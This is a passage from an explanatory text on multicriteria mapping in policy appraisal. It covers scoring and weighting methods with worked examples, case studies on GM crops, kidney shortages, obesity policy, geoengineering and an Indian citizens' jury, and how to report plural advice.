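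Participants can also add their own options. For example, someone who thinks the team described composting badly scores the core option as written and then adds a better version. The analyst cannot compare added options across participants because each person defines them differently.

The question, the participants and the options depend on one another, so the team has to settle them together. A panel drawn from opposing sides can check the choices for bias. This takes time, but it may be the only check on decisions the team makes before the participants begin their appraisals.

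### Criteria and scores

Participants next name the criteria they would use to compare the options. Coburn and colleagues advise against giving them a common list because even an optional one can steer people, though it would save time and make the answers easier to compare. They suggest starting with three or four criteria and stopping at about twelve, when scoring becomes exhausting. With only one or two, the criteria tend to be too vague to score well.

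Criteria should not overlap. A participant who lists both "cost to industry" and "cost to society" should leave industry's costs out of the second, or they will count twice. Every criterion applies to every option, so a participant who marks down the incinerator for noise has to consider how noisy the composting plant would be.

The participant then gives each option a pessimistic and an optimistic score under each criterion, usually on a scale up to 100. A single score would hide what the participant doesn't know. The two scores may differ because evidence is missing, or because performance depends on circumstances or on an assumption, such as whether the operator will maintain the filters. The interviewer writes down the reasons, and the software requires a note for the lowest and highest scores under each criterion. Two people might both score an incinerator's safety at 30 to 60, one because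 toxicologists disagree and the other because she distrusts the company. Only the notes show that a new toxicology study might change the first person's mind but not the second's.

Scores measure how much performance matters to the participant. Equal gaps should stand for equal improvements, so moving from 40 to 50 should matter as much as moving from 80 to 90. Published figures cannot go straight into the table, even though they would look more objective, because saving £10 million, for example, may matter a great deal to a city close to bankruptcy and much less to a rich one.

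Participants also decide how pessimistic to be. If they ask, the interviewer tells them to use whatever seems reasonably likely. This is easy to follow, but one person's range may cover nearly everything that could happen while another's covers only the usual cases. Participants can state a level of confidence, such as 75 per cent. If they don't, a wide range may reflect the participant's caution rather than poor understanding of the option.

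### Weights and totals

Participants weight each criterion to show how much it matters. They should base the weight on the difference between the worst and best scores under that criterion, not on how important the criterion is in general. If the options differ in cost by £50 million and in safety by one minor injury a year, cost may deserve the larger weight even from somebody who generally cares far more about safety.

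Coburn and colleagues describe two ways to begin weighting the criteria. The participant can give the least important criterion a weight of 10 and work upwards, or give a familiar criterion such as cost a weight of 50 and compare the others with it. They consider both valid but recommend starting from the least important. Starting from cost may be easier for someone used to thinking in money, but it risks leading them to judge every other criterion in monetary terms.

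The software divides each weight by the sum of all the weights, so that they add up to 1. It then calculates a total for each option:

*R*ᵢ = Σ *w*ⱼ *s*ᵢⱼ

Here *s*ᵢⱼ is the score of option *i* under criterion *j*, and *w*ⱼ is the weight of that criterion. The software multiplies each score by the criterion's weight and adds the results, once for the pessimistic scores and once for the optimistic ones. The manual calls the total a "rank", although it is a number from 0 to 100, not a position in a ranking.

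The interviewer keeps the totals hidden until the participant has set all the weights, then shows them and asks whether anything is surprising. Participants may then change their weights, which lets them correct a careless choice but also lets them work backwards from the answer they wanted. Coburn and colleagues accept this risk. The interviewer asks for a reason, records it, and after the interview separately notes any suspicion that the change was tactical. Participants may also revise their scores, but should have a better reason than disliking the result. The totals are best read as a position that the participant is prepared to explain, since the calculation cannot show how they came to hold it.

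### A worked example

Suppose a city is comparing a recycling scheme, option X, with an incinerator that would also heat nearby homes, option Y. A nurse and a housing officer appraise each option on safety and benefit. For simplicity, they agree on all the scores.

| Option | Safety | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| X: recycling | 70–80 | 20–40 |
| Y: incinerator | 30–60 | 70–90 |

The nurse gives safety a weight of 0.8 and benefit a weight of 0.2. Her pessimistic total for recycling is 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20, or 60, and her optimistic total is 0.8 × 80 + 0.2 × 40, or 72. Her totals for the incinerator range from 38 to 66. She prefers recycling, but the ranges overlap, so an incinerator that turned out very well would score higher than a recycling scheme that turned out badly.

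The housing officer weights safety at 0.3 and benefit at 0.7. Recycling scores 35 to 52 and the incinerator 58 to 81, so he prefers the incinerator even if it does as badly as he thinks likely and recycling does as well as he thinks likely.

An analyst who averaged their weights would use 0.55 and 0.45. Recycling would score 47.5 to 62 and the incinerator 48 to 73.5, which puts the incinerator ahead at both ends of the range. Reporting that "participants favoured the incinerator" would hide the preference of half the participants.

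The software adds a step before it applies the weights. Because participants may use any scale they like, it stretches the scores under each criterion so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

*s* = (*P* − *L*) ÷ (*H* − *L*)

*P* is the participant's original score, and *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest scores any option received under that criterion. For safety, *L* is 30 and *H* is 80, so recycling's score of 70 becomes 0.8. The table gives the totals with and without this step, multiplied by 100 where necessary.

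| Weights | X, original scores | Y, original scores | X, stretched scores | Y, stretched scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | 60–72 | 38–66 | 64–86 | 14–68 |
| Housing officer | 35–52 | 58–81 | 24–50 | 50–88 |
| Average of the two | 47.5–62 | 48–73.5 | 44–68 | 32–78 |

The nurse still prefers recycling and the housing officer still prefers the incinerator, but a technical choice has removed the incinerator's lead in the average, the only result a careless report would have published. The midpoints are now 56 for recycling and 55 for the incinerator, which is practically a tie.

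Stretching the scores also makes the weights depend on which options are present. Suppose a third participant weights safety at 0.55 and benefit at 0.45, which gives the near tie in the last row. He then adds an open dump, which scores 0 on safety and somewhere in the middle on benefit. This shrinks the safety gap between the other two options, and if he keeps the same weights, the midpoints become 58 for recycling and 70 for the incinerator.

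He can correct this by setting the weights again. The safety scores now span 80 points instead of 50, so he is weighing a larger difference, and a consistent weight of about 0.66 would restore the near tie. Interviewers should therefore revisit the weights whenever an added option widens the range of scores, and analysts should be wary of any total for which the interviewer did not.

### Refusals and criteria that only one person holds

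Some people will not trade one criterion against others. Suppose the housing officer believes that nobody should burn waste beside people's homes without their consent. The interviewer records this as a principle, and the officer marks each option as acceptable or unacceptable under it. If the officer marks the incinerator unacceptable, the software flags it as ruled out, however high its total.

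The interviewer could instead make consent an ordinary criterion. Suppose the housing officer gives it a weight of 0.2 and reduces his other weights to make room. Suppose also that recycling scores 100 on consent and the incinerator scores 0. On the stretched scores, recycling then gets 39 to 60 and the incinerator 40 to 70, so the incinerator still ranks higher even though he considers it unacceptable.

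Many economists regard refusals like his as irrational, because they mean that no benefit, however large, could compensate. Coburn and colleagues reply that dictionaries also follow a strict order of priorities, since a word beginning with A comes before a word beginning with B whatever letters follow. This shows that such an order can be consistent, but not that a particular refusal is wise. Somebody who refused every risk to health, however small, would have to reject recycling lorries as well. The method also allows a more moderate position, in which a participant refuses any option below some level of safety and, for the rest, trades safety against other criteria.

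A refusal doesn't veto the option for everyone else. The group chart marks the option and gives the number of participants who ruled it out. It also keeps the option's bar, so a reader who looks only at bar lengths could mistake a widely rejected option for a popular one. Participants with several principles rank them by importance, which helps if every option breaks at least one.

A criterion that only one person raises needs similar care. Suppose that only one of 20 participants, a scrap collector, mentions the loss of informal work, and that she gives it a weight of 0.4. If the analyst averages the weights and treats everybody else's as zero, its weight falls to 0.02 and it has almost no effect on the result. But the other 19 may not have thought of it. The team can find out by sending participants the interim results, which Coburn and colleagues recommend where the scale of the project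 allows.

The chart of weights can mislead here too. It shows the range of weights that participants gave to each group of criteria, so a criterion that only one participant used appears as a single point. That looks like perfect agreement, even though everyone else left the criterion out.

### Comparing the participants

To find patterns, the analyst groups participants into perspectives, criteria into issues and options into clusters. The analyst can group participants by characteristics the team knew beforehand, such as participants' jobs, or by how they answered. Grouping by job makes it harder to invent a pattern after seeing the results, but it may put people together who disagree strongly. Groups based on answers fit the data better, but they also make it easier for the analyst to find a pattern they hoped for. Coburn and colleagues suggest moving between the two methods, having several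 analysts try different groupings, and looking as hard for counter-examples as for examples.

For each option, the main group chart shows a thin line from the lowest total anyone gave to the highest, and a thick bar from the average pessimistic total to the average optimistic one. The line shows how far apart the participants are, but one person's extreme total can lengthen it. An extreme total affects the bar less, but the bar can make a group look more united than it is.

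The software also reports "uncertainty", meaning how far apart each participant's own two scores are, and "ambiguity", meaning how far participants differ from one another. This is a good distinction, but the averages in the manual's annex don't capture it. Average uncertainty is the average gap between optimistic and pessimistic results, and average ambiguity is the average optimistic result minus the average pessimistic one, so the two are always equal. If one participant gives an option exactly 20 and another gives it exactly 80, both averages are zero, even though the participants disagree widely. The gap between the extremes, 60 in this case, does show the disagreement, so it is the figure to use instead of the average.

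A newer kind of chart compares two options at a time. For each participant, the analyst calculates how far apart the two options' ranges are:

separation = |*P*ᴀ − *P*ʙ + *O*ᴀ − *O*ʙ| ÷ 2(*H* − *L*)

*P* and *O* are the pessimistic and optimistic totals of options A and B, *H* is the higher of the two optimistic totals, and *L* is the lower of the two pessimistic totals. On the stretched scores, the nurse favours recycling with a separation of 0.47, and the housing officer favours the incinerator with a separation of 0.50. The chart gives each participant a blue or red cell to show which option they favour, with a darker shade for a larger separation. A mix of blue and red cells shows that the group is divided.

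Coburn and colleagues then add up the separations into a "merit order" for the whole group, and call it an unambiguous picture of the general ordering. That claim is too strong, because in the example the merit order puts the incinerator ahead by 0.03, while the midpoints of the averaged totals put recycling ahead by about 1 point in 100. The merit order keeps more information about individuals than an average does, but it is still one of several ways to combine the views of people who disagree, so the coloured cells are the better summary.

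### Decision analysis and Q method

Multicriteria mapping uses much the same arithmetic as multicriteria decision analysis, which governments and companies have used for decades. British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, describes decision analysis as a way to select from or rank a set of choices. It also recommends weighing the difference between the best and worst options, which it calls "swing weighting", and testing how firm the final selection is.

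The two methods differ mainly in how they handle disagreement. In a typical decision analysis, experts and decision-makers meet, agree on one set of criteria, and try to settle the scores and weights before the analyst calculates a result. In a mapping exercise, each participant keeps their own criteria, scores and weights. Meeting lets people correct each other's mistakes, and the group leaves with a recommendation. This suits an organisation with the authority to set its own priorities, such as the hospital buying scanners out of one budget. It works less well when the participants are rivals, because the most senior or talkative person may set the weights, or the group may settle on a compromise like 0.55 and 0.45 that nobody believes in.

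Mapping takes longer than an ordinary decision analysis. *Multi Criteria Mapping*, a short guide to the method from the University of Sussex, gives a timescale of months. An analyst with less time can get some of the benefit by doing an ordinary decision analysis and publishing the result under each faction's weights. This would still not show the factions' refusals or any of their criteria that the analysis left out.

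Q method, which the psychologist William Stephenson introduced in the 1930s, is a way to find out who thinks alike. Participants sort a set of statements from most disagree to most agree, and the researcher looks for people whose sorts are similar. Suppose three people place five statements about waste on a scale from −2 to 2, using each value once.

| Statement | Nurse | Gardener | Plant manager |
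|---|---|---|---|
| Residents should have a veto | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| Burning waste discourages recycling | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Waste is mainly a matter of cost | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Households will never sort properly | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Modern incinerators are safe | −2 | −2 | 2 |

To compare two people, the researcher multiplies the places they gave each statement, adds up the results and divides by 10, the highest sum possible here. The result is their correlation, which is 0.9 for the nurse and the gardener and −0.9 for the nurse and the plant manager. Real studies use many more statements, and they use statistical methods to find groups of similar sorts.

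The groups come from the participants' answers, so the researcher does not have to guess them from job titles. But the researcher still chooses the statements and decides how many groups to report. Q method also does not show which options people would choose. The nurse and the gardener might share an outlook on waste and still prefer different schemes once they have scored them. Coburn and colleagues suggest using Q method, among other methods, to help define the core options. A team could also use it to identify which viewpoints to recruit for, and then use mapping to see which options people with each viewpoint favour and under what conditions.

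### How a mapping exercise goes wrong

A team that recruits too narrowly gets results that look like consensus. The ranges of totals are short, the same few criteria keep coming up, and nobody rules out any options. Real agreement can look the same, so the results alone can't distinguish the two. A reader can list the people who would lose from the leading option and check whether the team interviewed any of them. The team can also interview a few outsiders late in the project. If they raise new criteria, or their totals fall well outside the existing range, recruitment stopped too early.

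If a sponsor fixes the options, participants often reveal it by objecting to the definitions or by repeatedly adding the same missing option. Suppose a waste company pays for a study whose core options are three incinerator designs, and 14 of 20 participants add recycling and score it above all three. That would be the study's most important result, but the group charts leave out added options, so readers need to see a list of what participants added. Coburn and colleagues tell teams to ask which excluded option is the most obvious, and a sponsor's study deserves suspicion if its team doesn't answer that question.

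False precision is easiest to spot in the gap between an option's pessimistic and optimistic scores. A participant who scores a new technology at 62 to 64 on long-term safety is claiming to know a great deal, and the notes should include the basis for that claim. Other signs are gaps of the same width for every option and differences of two or three points reported as results. Totals can also be too vague, because the pessimistic total is what an option gets if it does badly on every criterion at once, which may be as unlikely as the combined extremes in an interval analysis.

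Teams are most often tempted to report a group average as the finding, because sponsors want to know which option came first. Signs of this are a chart with bars but no lines for the extremes, no count of refusals, and a sentence that begins "overall, participants preferred". Such an average depends on whom the team invited. On the stretched scores, a group of three people who share the nurse's weights and one who shares the housing officer's gives average midpoints of 65 for recycling and 48 for the incinerator. Reversing the proportions gives 46 and 62. The team recruited people to cover a range of views, not in proportion to how many people hold each view, so it had no reason to prefer either mix. A sponsor who understood this could determine which option came first by deciding whom to invite.

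## What opened-up appraisals have found

Since the late 1990s, researchers have used multicriteria mapping to compare options for energy, food, radioactive waste, obesity, organ shortages and climate change. Participants disagreed, often widely, but in several projects they also favoured or opposed some of the same options. How much weight that agreement deserves depends on whom the researchers interviewed and what they asked them to compare.

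### Genetically modified oilseed rape

Stirling and Sue Mayer, of the campaign group GeneWatch, ran the first full project while Britain was debating whether to allow genetically modified (GM) crops. They reported it in *Rethinking risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 1999). Unilever, a large food manufacturer, paid for the work, and environmental and consumer groups advised on it. Having a food company and a critic of the technology behind the same study made it harder for either side to dismiss the results as the other's propaganda.

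Stirling and Mayer asked how British farmers should grow oilseed rape, whereas a regulator normally asks whether one GM crop is safe enough to release. They offered twelve participants six core options: organic farming, integrated pest management, conventional farming, and three ways of growing a GM variety. Under the GM options, farmers and food companies would keep the crop separate and label it, monitor it after release, or follow voluntary limits on where to plant it. The University of Sussex's *Case studies* describes the participants as leading figures from GM companies, government bodies, scientific advisory committees, research institutes and environmental organisations.

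The variation that Stirling and colleagues report among the twelve participants is better evidence that framing matters than the variation among the 63 electricity studies. All twelve appraised the same core options for the same country at about the same time, so differences in place and date cannot explain why their results varied. They framed the appraisal differently by choosing their own criteria and weights, so one participant could leave out a harm that another included. Some of the variation may also come from different judgements about how well the options would perform.

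*A Novel Approach to the Appraisal of Technological Risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2001) claims only "modest insights" for policy on the choice of farming system. *Precautionary approaches to the appraisal of risk* (Stirling and Mayer, 2000) makes a bolder claim about regulation, that the results were more complete than an orthodox risk assessment because participants could raise any issue and consider many alternatives to GM crops. Greater coverage is almost guaranteed when participants can add whatever they like, however, and it does not make the scores more accurate.

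Stirling and Mayer's comparison with European rules, in *Finding a Precautionary Approach to Technological Developments*, is more informative. They found that the official system excluded many issues of public concern, involved the public too little and compared too few options. Their own pilot also involved the public too little, since every participant was a specialist or a senior figure in an organisation.

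British field trials that reported in 2003 show why the missing comparisons matter. The researchers compared GM crops only with conventional versions of the same crops. GM oilseed rape was worse for farmland wildlife, but GM maize was better, partly because most farmers had treated the conventional maize with atrazine, a weedkiller that the European Union was about to withdraw. The trials did not show how either kind of maize compared with an organic crop.

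The team presented the pilot's results to the senior minister responsible, but nobody has traced a decision to those results. A few years later, *Response to Derek Burke and others from Andy Stirling and Sue Mayer* (Mayer and Stirling, 2004), written for biologists, argued that experts alone should not decide which questions to ask about GM crops or which comparisons to make.

### Citizens and specialists on the kidney shortage

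Researchers at Sussex, University College London and the Policy Studies Institute designed deliberative mapping to include the lay people the GM pilot had left out. The Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, paid them to try it on the "kidney gap", the national shortage of kidneys for transplant. Policies for closing the gap range from better transplant services to new laws on consent and the use of animal organs, so the choice involves both medical uncertainty and moral disagreement.

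Deliberative mapping has two strands. Specialists appraise the options in ordinary mapping interviews, while panels of citizens work through the same steps together over several meetings. The groups meet at a joint workshop, where citizens can question the specialists before finalizing their own scores. Keeping the groups apart for most of the process limits the influence of the most confident expert.

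In the kidney study, Gail Davies and colleagues ran four citizens' panels in the London borough of Camden. The members had varied backgrounds and no prior knowledge of the subject, and each panel took a few weeks. The University of Sussex reports that the results showed wide uncertainty and disagreement, but some policies ranked clearly above others.

That result carries more weight with four panels than it would with one, because a single panel may follow its most persuasive member, and four separate panels are less likely to make the same mistake. However, the panels shared a borough, a research team and a set of specialists, so they could all have picked up the same error from a briefing.

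The order of events also helps an analyst work out why people disagree. Suppose a panel of citizens scores animal organs well on safety, then hears a virologist explain how infections could cross from pigs to people. If the panel lowers its score, the earlier gap between citizens and specialists was at least partly about knowledge. If the citizens accept everything the virologist says and still differ from the specialists, the gap is more likely to be about values. An analyst who recorded only the final scores would see the same kind of difference in both cases.

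Involve, a British charity that promotes public participation, lists several weaknesses of the method in *Deliberative mapping*. Few people know how to run the process, it is not very good at improving relations between groups, and it cannot deliver a consensus or a shared vision. The lack of consensus is a weakness only for a sponsor who needs one. The shortage of people who can run the process is more serious for a health service that wants to use the method without hiring its inventors.

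The team discussed its work with the Department of Health, the National Health Service and the institute that decides which treatments the service should fund. Officials therefore knew about the study, but the meetings are not evidence that they acted on it. Wales introduced presumed consent for organ donation in 2015 and England in 2020. By then many other people had examined the question, so nobody could trace either law to the study's four panels in Camden.

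### Obesity policy in nine countries

From 2003 to 2006, the European Commission funded a much larger project, PorGrow, on what governments should do about rising obesity. Erik Millstone of Sussex led 27 researchers in Cyprus, Finland, France, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom. Their work is the best evidence so far that an opened-up appraisal can find agreement.

In every country, the researchers aimed to interview one person from each of the same 21 categories, which included farmers, food processors, advertisers, drug companies, teachers, consumer groups, and health and finance ministries. González-Zapata, Alvarez-Dardet and colleagues (2008) explain in *Policy options for obesity in Europe* that the national teams looked for the most senior people who could speak for each category. The paper gives the total number of interviewees as 189.

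The partners began with 28 possible policies and agreed on seven core options and 13 that participants could choose to appraise. The core options were changes to transport and planning, better community sports facilities, limits on food sales in public institutions, compulsory nutrition labels, controls on food advertising, subsidies for healthy foods and taxes on foods that promote obesity.

González-Zapata and colleagues found "surprisingly similar" evaluations when they compared the 27 public health specialists with the other 162 participants, although many people had assumed that public health specialists and the food industry were far apart. Both groups put education first, including lessons on food and health in schools. Better sports facilities, compulsory labels and controls on advertising also did well.

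*Policy options for responding to obesity*, the summary from Sussex's science policy unit (SPRU), reports broad agreement that governments would need a package of measures. Participants thought education would work only if people could also find clear labels, healthier food and places to exercise. They expected controls on advertising to do more good than other information policies, but thought labels more feasible and acceptable. They disliked taxes and subsidies, and thought transport changes would bring wide benefits, but slowly and at high public cost.

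The charts also record how many people ruled out each core option on principle.

| Core option | Public health specialists (27) | Everyone else (162) |
|---|---|---|
| Transport and planning | 0 | 0 |
| Community sports facilities | 0 | 0 |
| Food sales in public institutions | 0 | 1 |
| Compulsory nutrition labels | 0 | 2 |
| Controls on advertising | 0 | 4 |
| Subsidies for healthy foods | 0 | 4 |
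| Taxes on obesity-promoting foods | 1 | 6 |

Only seven of 189 people refused outright to consider taxes, even though taxes were the core option refused most often. Most of those who disliked taxes still weighed them against the alternatives and gave them low scores. A government would find this opposition easier to change than a refusal on principle, because a better-designed tax might score higher.

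The agreement may have been weaker than these results suggest. Only about 36 of the 162 "others", from four of the 21 categories, represented farming and large food processors, caterers and retailers. The rest included trade unions, school caterers, gym operators and health officials, many of whom had no commercial reason to oppose the specialists. González-Zapata and colleagues also compared the private sector separately, but that group included life insurers and health-food shops.

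The optional policies may also have higher average scores than if everyone had appraised them, because people who chose to appraise a policy may already have thought well of it. Nearly three-quarters of participants chose food education in schools, and about two-thirds chose health education for the general public. Comparing the scores for these policies with the score for taxes, which nearly everybody had to appraise, could therefore favour education.

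SPRU also reports that participants widely considered technological measures, such as weight-loss medicines, artificial sweeteners and pedometers, to be ineffective and unacceptable. Fewer than a fifth of participants appraised any one of these measures. Some of those who didn't may have thought it hopeless, which would support SPRU's claim, but others may have run out of time.

The regional findings are especially fragile because the groups were small. Public health specialists from outside the Mediterranean countries (15 people) supported medicines, while those from Mediterranean countries (12 people) preferred pedometers. If they chose these options at the same rate as other participants, at most three people in either group scored the option their group reportedly favoured.

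SPRU's statement that participants cared less about costs than about benefits and feasibility could also mislead someone who reads only the summary. Only one of the 21 participant categories came from a finance ministry, and González-Zapata and colleagues report that public health specialists treated cost to the public sector as one of their two most important criteria, along with whether a policy would work.

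A Commission official wrote in the foreword to the project's own summary that the results would be a valuable resource for proposals the Commission was preparing for 2007. This is evidence of interest, though such a foreword is unlikely to be critical. Neither the foreword nor the summary identifies a policy that changed because of the project.

González-Zapata and colleagues advised governments to avoid contentious options such as taxes until public opinion changed, although PorGrow had interviewed representatives of organisations, not a sample of the public. Hungary began taxing foods high in sugar or salt in 2011, and France, Britain and Poland began taxing sugary drinks in 2012, 2018 and 2021 respectively. All four countries had taken part in PorGrow. The interviews may have recorded opinion accurately in 2005, but they were a poor guide to what would be politically possible ten years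 later.

### Geoengineering against cutting emissions

PorGrow tested many options within a fairly familiar debate. Researchers studying geoengineering changed the debate about it by adding options that earlier appraisals had mostly left out. Geoengineering is deliberate, large-scale intervention in the climate, such as spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere or removing carbon dioxide from the air.

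Earlier appraisals mostly compared geoengineering proposals with one another. In a well-known 2009 report, the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, rated reflective particles highly for effectiveness, affordability and speed, but poorly for safety. It also said that cutting emissions should come first. But a reader looking for the best geoengineering proposal could conclude that the particles were a strong option, since most of the others were slower or more expensive.

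Rob Bellamy, Jason Chilvers and colleagues at the University of East Anglia asked how best to tackle climate change, and compared geoengineering proposals with other strategies. They interviewed specialists from universities, civil society, government and industry, and ran citizens' panels in parallel. Participants held very different views and were very uncertain about how the options would perform. Even so, options that reduce greenhouse gas emissions, such as renewable energy and lower-carbon living, consistently outperformed geoengineering, according to the University of Sussex's summary.

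The finding is stronger because it held across both strands and despite the wide uncertainty. A skilled advocate might persuade a panel of citizens that geoengineering is reckless, but would find it harder to also sway engineers and officials who were interviewed separately.

Supporters of geoengineering research could accept every score and still object to comparing geoengineering with ways of cutting emissions. Few of them want it to replace emissions cuts, and most see it as a supplement, or as a last resort if governments cut too slowly. Suppose a participant gives wind power 80 and reflective particles 30. Those scores rank wind higher as a way to tackle climate change, but they don't show whether a government that had already built all the wind power it could should study particles too. The useful comparison for that decision is between cutting emissions with a research programme and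 cutting emissions without one.

The studies are therefore good evidence against treating geoengineering as an alternative to cutting emissions. They are much weaker evidence about whether to fund research on it, because scores for single options do not show how well the options would work together. Their effect on policy is as hard to find as PorGrow's.

An option can also score well and still fail to spread. In Kenya, where the University of Sussex reports that 80 per cent of people rely on agriculture, government policy and research concentrate on improving maize. John Thompson and colleagues used multicriteria mapping to ask farmers, scientists, companies and officials about ways of staying with maize or moving away from it. They found that concern about climate change might create an opportunity for other crops, but farmers doubted that they could sell different produce, and traders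 were reluctant to take up root crops such as cassava and sweet potato. A ministry that wanted farmers to diversify would find it more useful to know about those obstacles than about the ranking.

### A jury that returned one verdict

The citizens' jury in Andhra Pradesh also had a broad subject, the future of food and farming in the state, but its organisers asked for a single verdict. How people responded to the jury afterwards is a good test of what an appraisal gains and loses by producing a closed result.

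The International Institute for Environment and Development (IIED), one of the two British institutes that helped convene the jury, describes a six-day exercise at a government farmers' centre in June and July 2001. According to the organisers' press release, reproduced by the campaign site GMWatch, the 19 jurors included 14 women and 13 dalits. They considered three scenarios for farming, and a five-member panel that included a retired Supreme Court judge and aid officials monitored the procedure.

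*Prajateerpu* (Pimbert and Wakeford, 2002) reports that the jurors rejected the state's Vision 2020 and called for self-reliance, community control over resources and respect for local knowledge. *The people's vision*, a later collection on the jury, reports that they also concluded that GM crops would do little for malnutrition in the foreseeable future.

The verdict combined factual claims with value judgements. Whether GM crops would reduce malnutrition is partly a factual question that crop scientists and nutritionists could investigate, but the jurors had as much authority as anyone to judge whether a village should value self-reliance above a higher cash income. In a mapping exercise, each juror would have scored the scenarios separately on nutrition and self-reliance. An official could then have disputed the nutrition scores with evidence while accepting the self-reliance scores as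 an accurate account of what these farmers wanted.

Separate scores would also have recorded the dissent that the single verdict left out. Readers cannot tell from the verdict whether, say, 18 jurors rejected contract farming and one hoped for a steady buyer, or the group was nearly split. The government's supporters could suspect a deep division, and the organisers could not easily disprove it.

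The choice of jurors gave critics a more specific argument. Stirling and colleagues record that the jurors came largely from areas where the Deccan Development Society, one of the Indian conveners, and its partner organisations were already working. It is easy to defend choosing poor farmers because the state had ignored them, but harder to defend choosing them from these areas, where they may have learned the conveners' views before hearing any witnesses.

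The critics also had interests to protect. Pimbert and Wakeford note in *An introduction to Prajateerpu* that the state received about 60 per cent of Britain's aid to India, and the jurors wanted foreign funding for Vision 2020 to stop. Kuruganti, Pimbert and Wakeford recount in *The people's vision* that the British minister for international development contacted the director of one of the two institutes. Within days, one of the report's two main authors was suspended and the other faced disciplinary action. One institute withdrew the report, and Indian groups responded by campaigning publicly against what they saw as censorship. Pimbert and Wakeford were the two main authors, so they are defending their own work in this account.

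A plural result might have made the jury harder to attack, because officials could not have discredited it by overturning one conclusion. But it might also have attracted far less attention. Jurors travelled to Britain to present the verdict to the aid ministry, and the organisers briefed members of parliament and the press. Indian farmers' rejection of a government plan was easier to report than a chart of 19 sets of scores would have been.

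Stirling and colleagues accept that appraisal as advocacy has value, provided the organisers declare their position and examine how it shaped the result. They also want citizens and development officials to review such work alongside academics. In this case, if the organisers had declared their position before the jury met, they would have answered some of the criticism, though probably not that from people whose funding was at stake.

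The publicity led to no obvious change in policy. India approved its first GM crop, Bt cotton, in March 2002, less than a year after the verdict. The government that had launched Vision 2020 lost the 2004 state election, but it lost for many reasons, and nobody could reasonably attribute the defeat to the 19-member jury.

### How strong the evidence is

These studies show agreement only among the people the researchers selected. PorGrow held one interview per category in each country, so its evidence on what French food retailers wanted came from a single person. A different retailer might have given different weights, and the researchers could not tell a company's position from an individual's opinion. Findings that recurred in all nine countries are better supported, because selection could explain them only if all nine teams had recruited people who were unusual in the same way. The GM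 pilot, with twelve participants, lacks this check.

Many of the studies also come from people with a stake in the method's success. The University of Sussex's *Publications and resources* lists 22 subjects on which researchers have used multicriteria mapping well, and Stirling is a named author of work on six of them, including the GM, kidney and obesity projects. The geoengineering researchers worked elsewhere, but they used his term, "opening up" appraisal, to describe their aim.

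Independent use has increased. The same list includes work on university policy in the Netherlands, wastewater farming near Bengaluru and the regulation of nanotechnology in Denmark. A doctoral student at Sussex completed 57 interviews in Britain and the United States on the governance of stem cell research, which suggests that one researcher can manage a fairly large project. But a university has no reason to include failures in a list of good applications of its own method, so readers cannot tell from the list how often the method fails.

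Although the university published a new manual in 2025, the newest applications on its list date from 2022 and include a study of groundwater in three African river basins. This gap is weak evidence of declining interest, because researchers may have used the method since 2022 without the university adding their work.

None of the projects measured its effect by comparing decisions made with and without it. A meeting with a minister, a favourable foreword and a newspaper report show that a result reached people, but officials could have read it carefully and still done what they had already planned. Effects could also go unnoticed, since the Kenyan interviews, for example, might influence a seed company years later without anyone citing them.

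Researchers could test reliability more easily than influence. Two teams could take the same question, recruit separately from the same broad range of people, and write up their results without seeing each other's. If both found that participants agreed on sports facilities and divided over taxes, a minister could put more trust in the pattern. If the teams found different patterns, they could swap participants' notes and work out whether the difference came from the choice of people or options, or from the way an analyst had grouped the answers. Using two teams would roughly double the cost, which is a serious obstacle for a project of PorGrow's size but not for one with twelve interviews of two or three hours each.

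## Reporting plural advice and still reaching a decision

Even if two teams running the same appraisal found the same pattern of agreement and dispute, a minister would still have to read the results and choose an option. A stack of charts and interview notes wouldn't help her much. Appraisers need to tell her, in a page or two, which option suits which assumptions and which options she can rule out.

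### Writing the advice

Suppose a coastal town has an ageing sea wall. The council could raise the wall, keep patching it, or move the 150 lowest homes inland and let salt marsh take their place. Analysts estimate each option's cost over 60 years in millions of pounds, including flood damage.

| Option | Sea rises slowly | Sea rises fast |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the wall | 60 | 110 |
| Move the homes | 75 | 75 |
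| Patch the wall | 90 | 160 |

The cost of moving includes houses, roads and pipes, but not the loss of a neighbourhood where some families have lived for generations. Residents say this loss is large, while the council's accountants say compensation would make up for it.

A closed-down report might read:

> We compared three options for the town's sea defences. On our central estimate of sea-level rise, raising the wall costs £15 million less than moving the homes and £30 million less than patching the existing wall. We recommend that the council raise the wall.

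Every figure in it is right, but a councillor could not tell that the "central estimate" is the slow one, or that the ranking changes if the sea rises fast. An opened-up version needs less than a hundred extra words:

> Raising the wall costs least if the sea rises slowly. If the sea rises fast, moving the 150 lowest homes costs £35 million less than raising the wall, so moving them is better unless the council values the loss of the neighbourhood at more than that. Our oceanographers disagree about how fast the sea will rise, but ten more years of measurements should narrow the gap. Measurements won't settle whether money can replace a neighbourhood, which residents and accountants disagree about. We advise against patching the wall, because it cost more than raising it in every case we tried. We did not consider a tidal barrier.

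The £35 million figure is more useful than saying the answer "depends on values", because councillors can ask themselves whether the neighbourhood is worth more than that. The paragraph also distinguishes the disagreement that evidence could reduce from the one the council has to settle itself. It rules out patching and identifies the option the analysts left out.

Writers should merge framings that lead to the same choice. If ten sets of assumptions favour only two options between them, the minister needs to read about those two. Writers should also say when one condition is much better supported than another. If nineteen of twenty oceanographers expected a slow rise, giving both cases equal space without reporting that split would mislead the council about the evidence.

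### The Monetary Policy Committee

Stirling's main example of plural advice in regular use is the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, whose nine members set the UK's main interest rate. In 2010 he praised it for publishing members' contrasting recommendations and their reasons, and asked why this was not normal in science advice.

For years the committee's minutes recorded how each member voted but mostly summarised the arguments by group. In November 2025, as Reuters reported, the Bank set out each member's views for the first time. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and the committee's chair, presented the change in *Monetary Policy Press Conference* (2025) as part of the Bank's response to a review by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve.

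The Bank of England's minutes, *Bank Rate maintained at 4%* (2025), record a 5–4 vote against a cut to 3.75 per cent. All nine members had the same staff forecast and the same two alternative scenarios. In one, past inflation keeps pushing up wages and prices. In the other, households spend less and inflation fades sooner. Catherine Mann took persistent inflation as her central case, while Alan Taylor thought the economy was weaker than the forecast implied.

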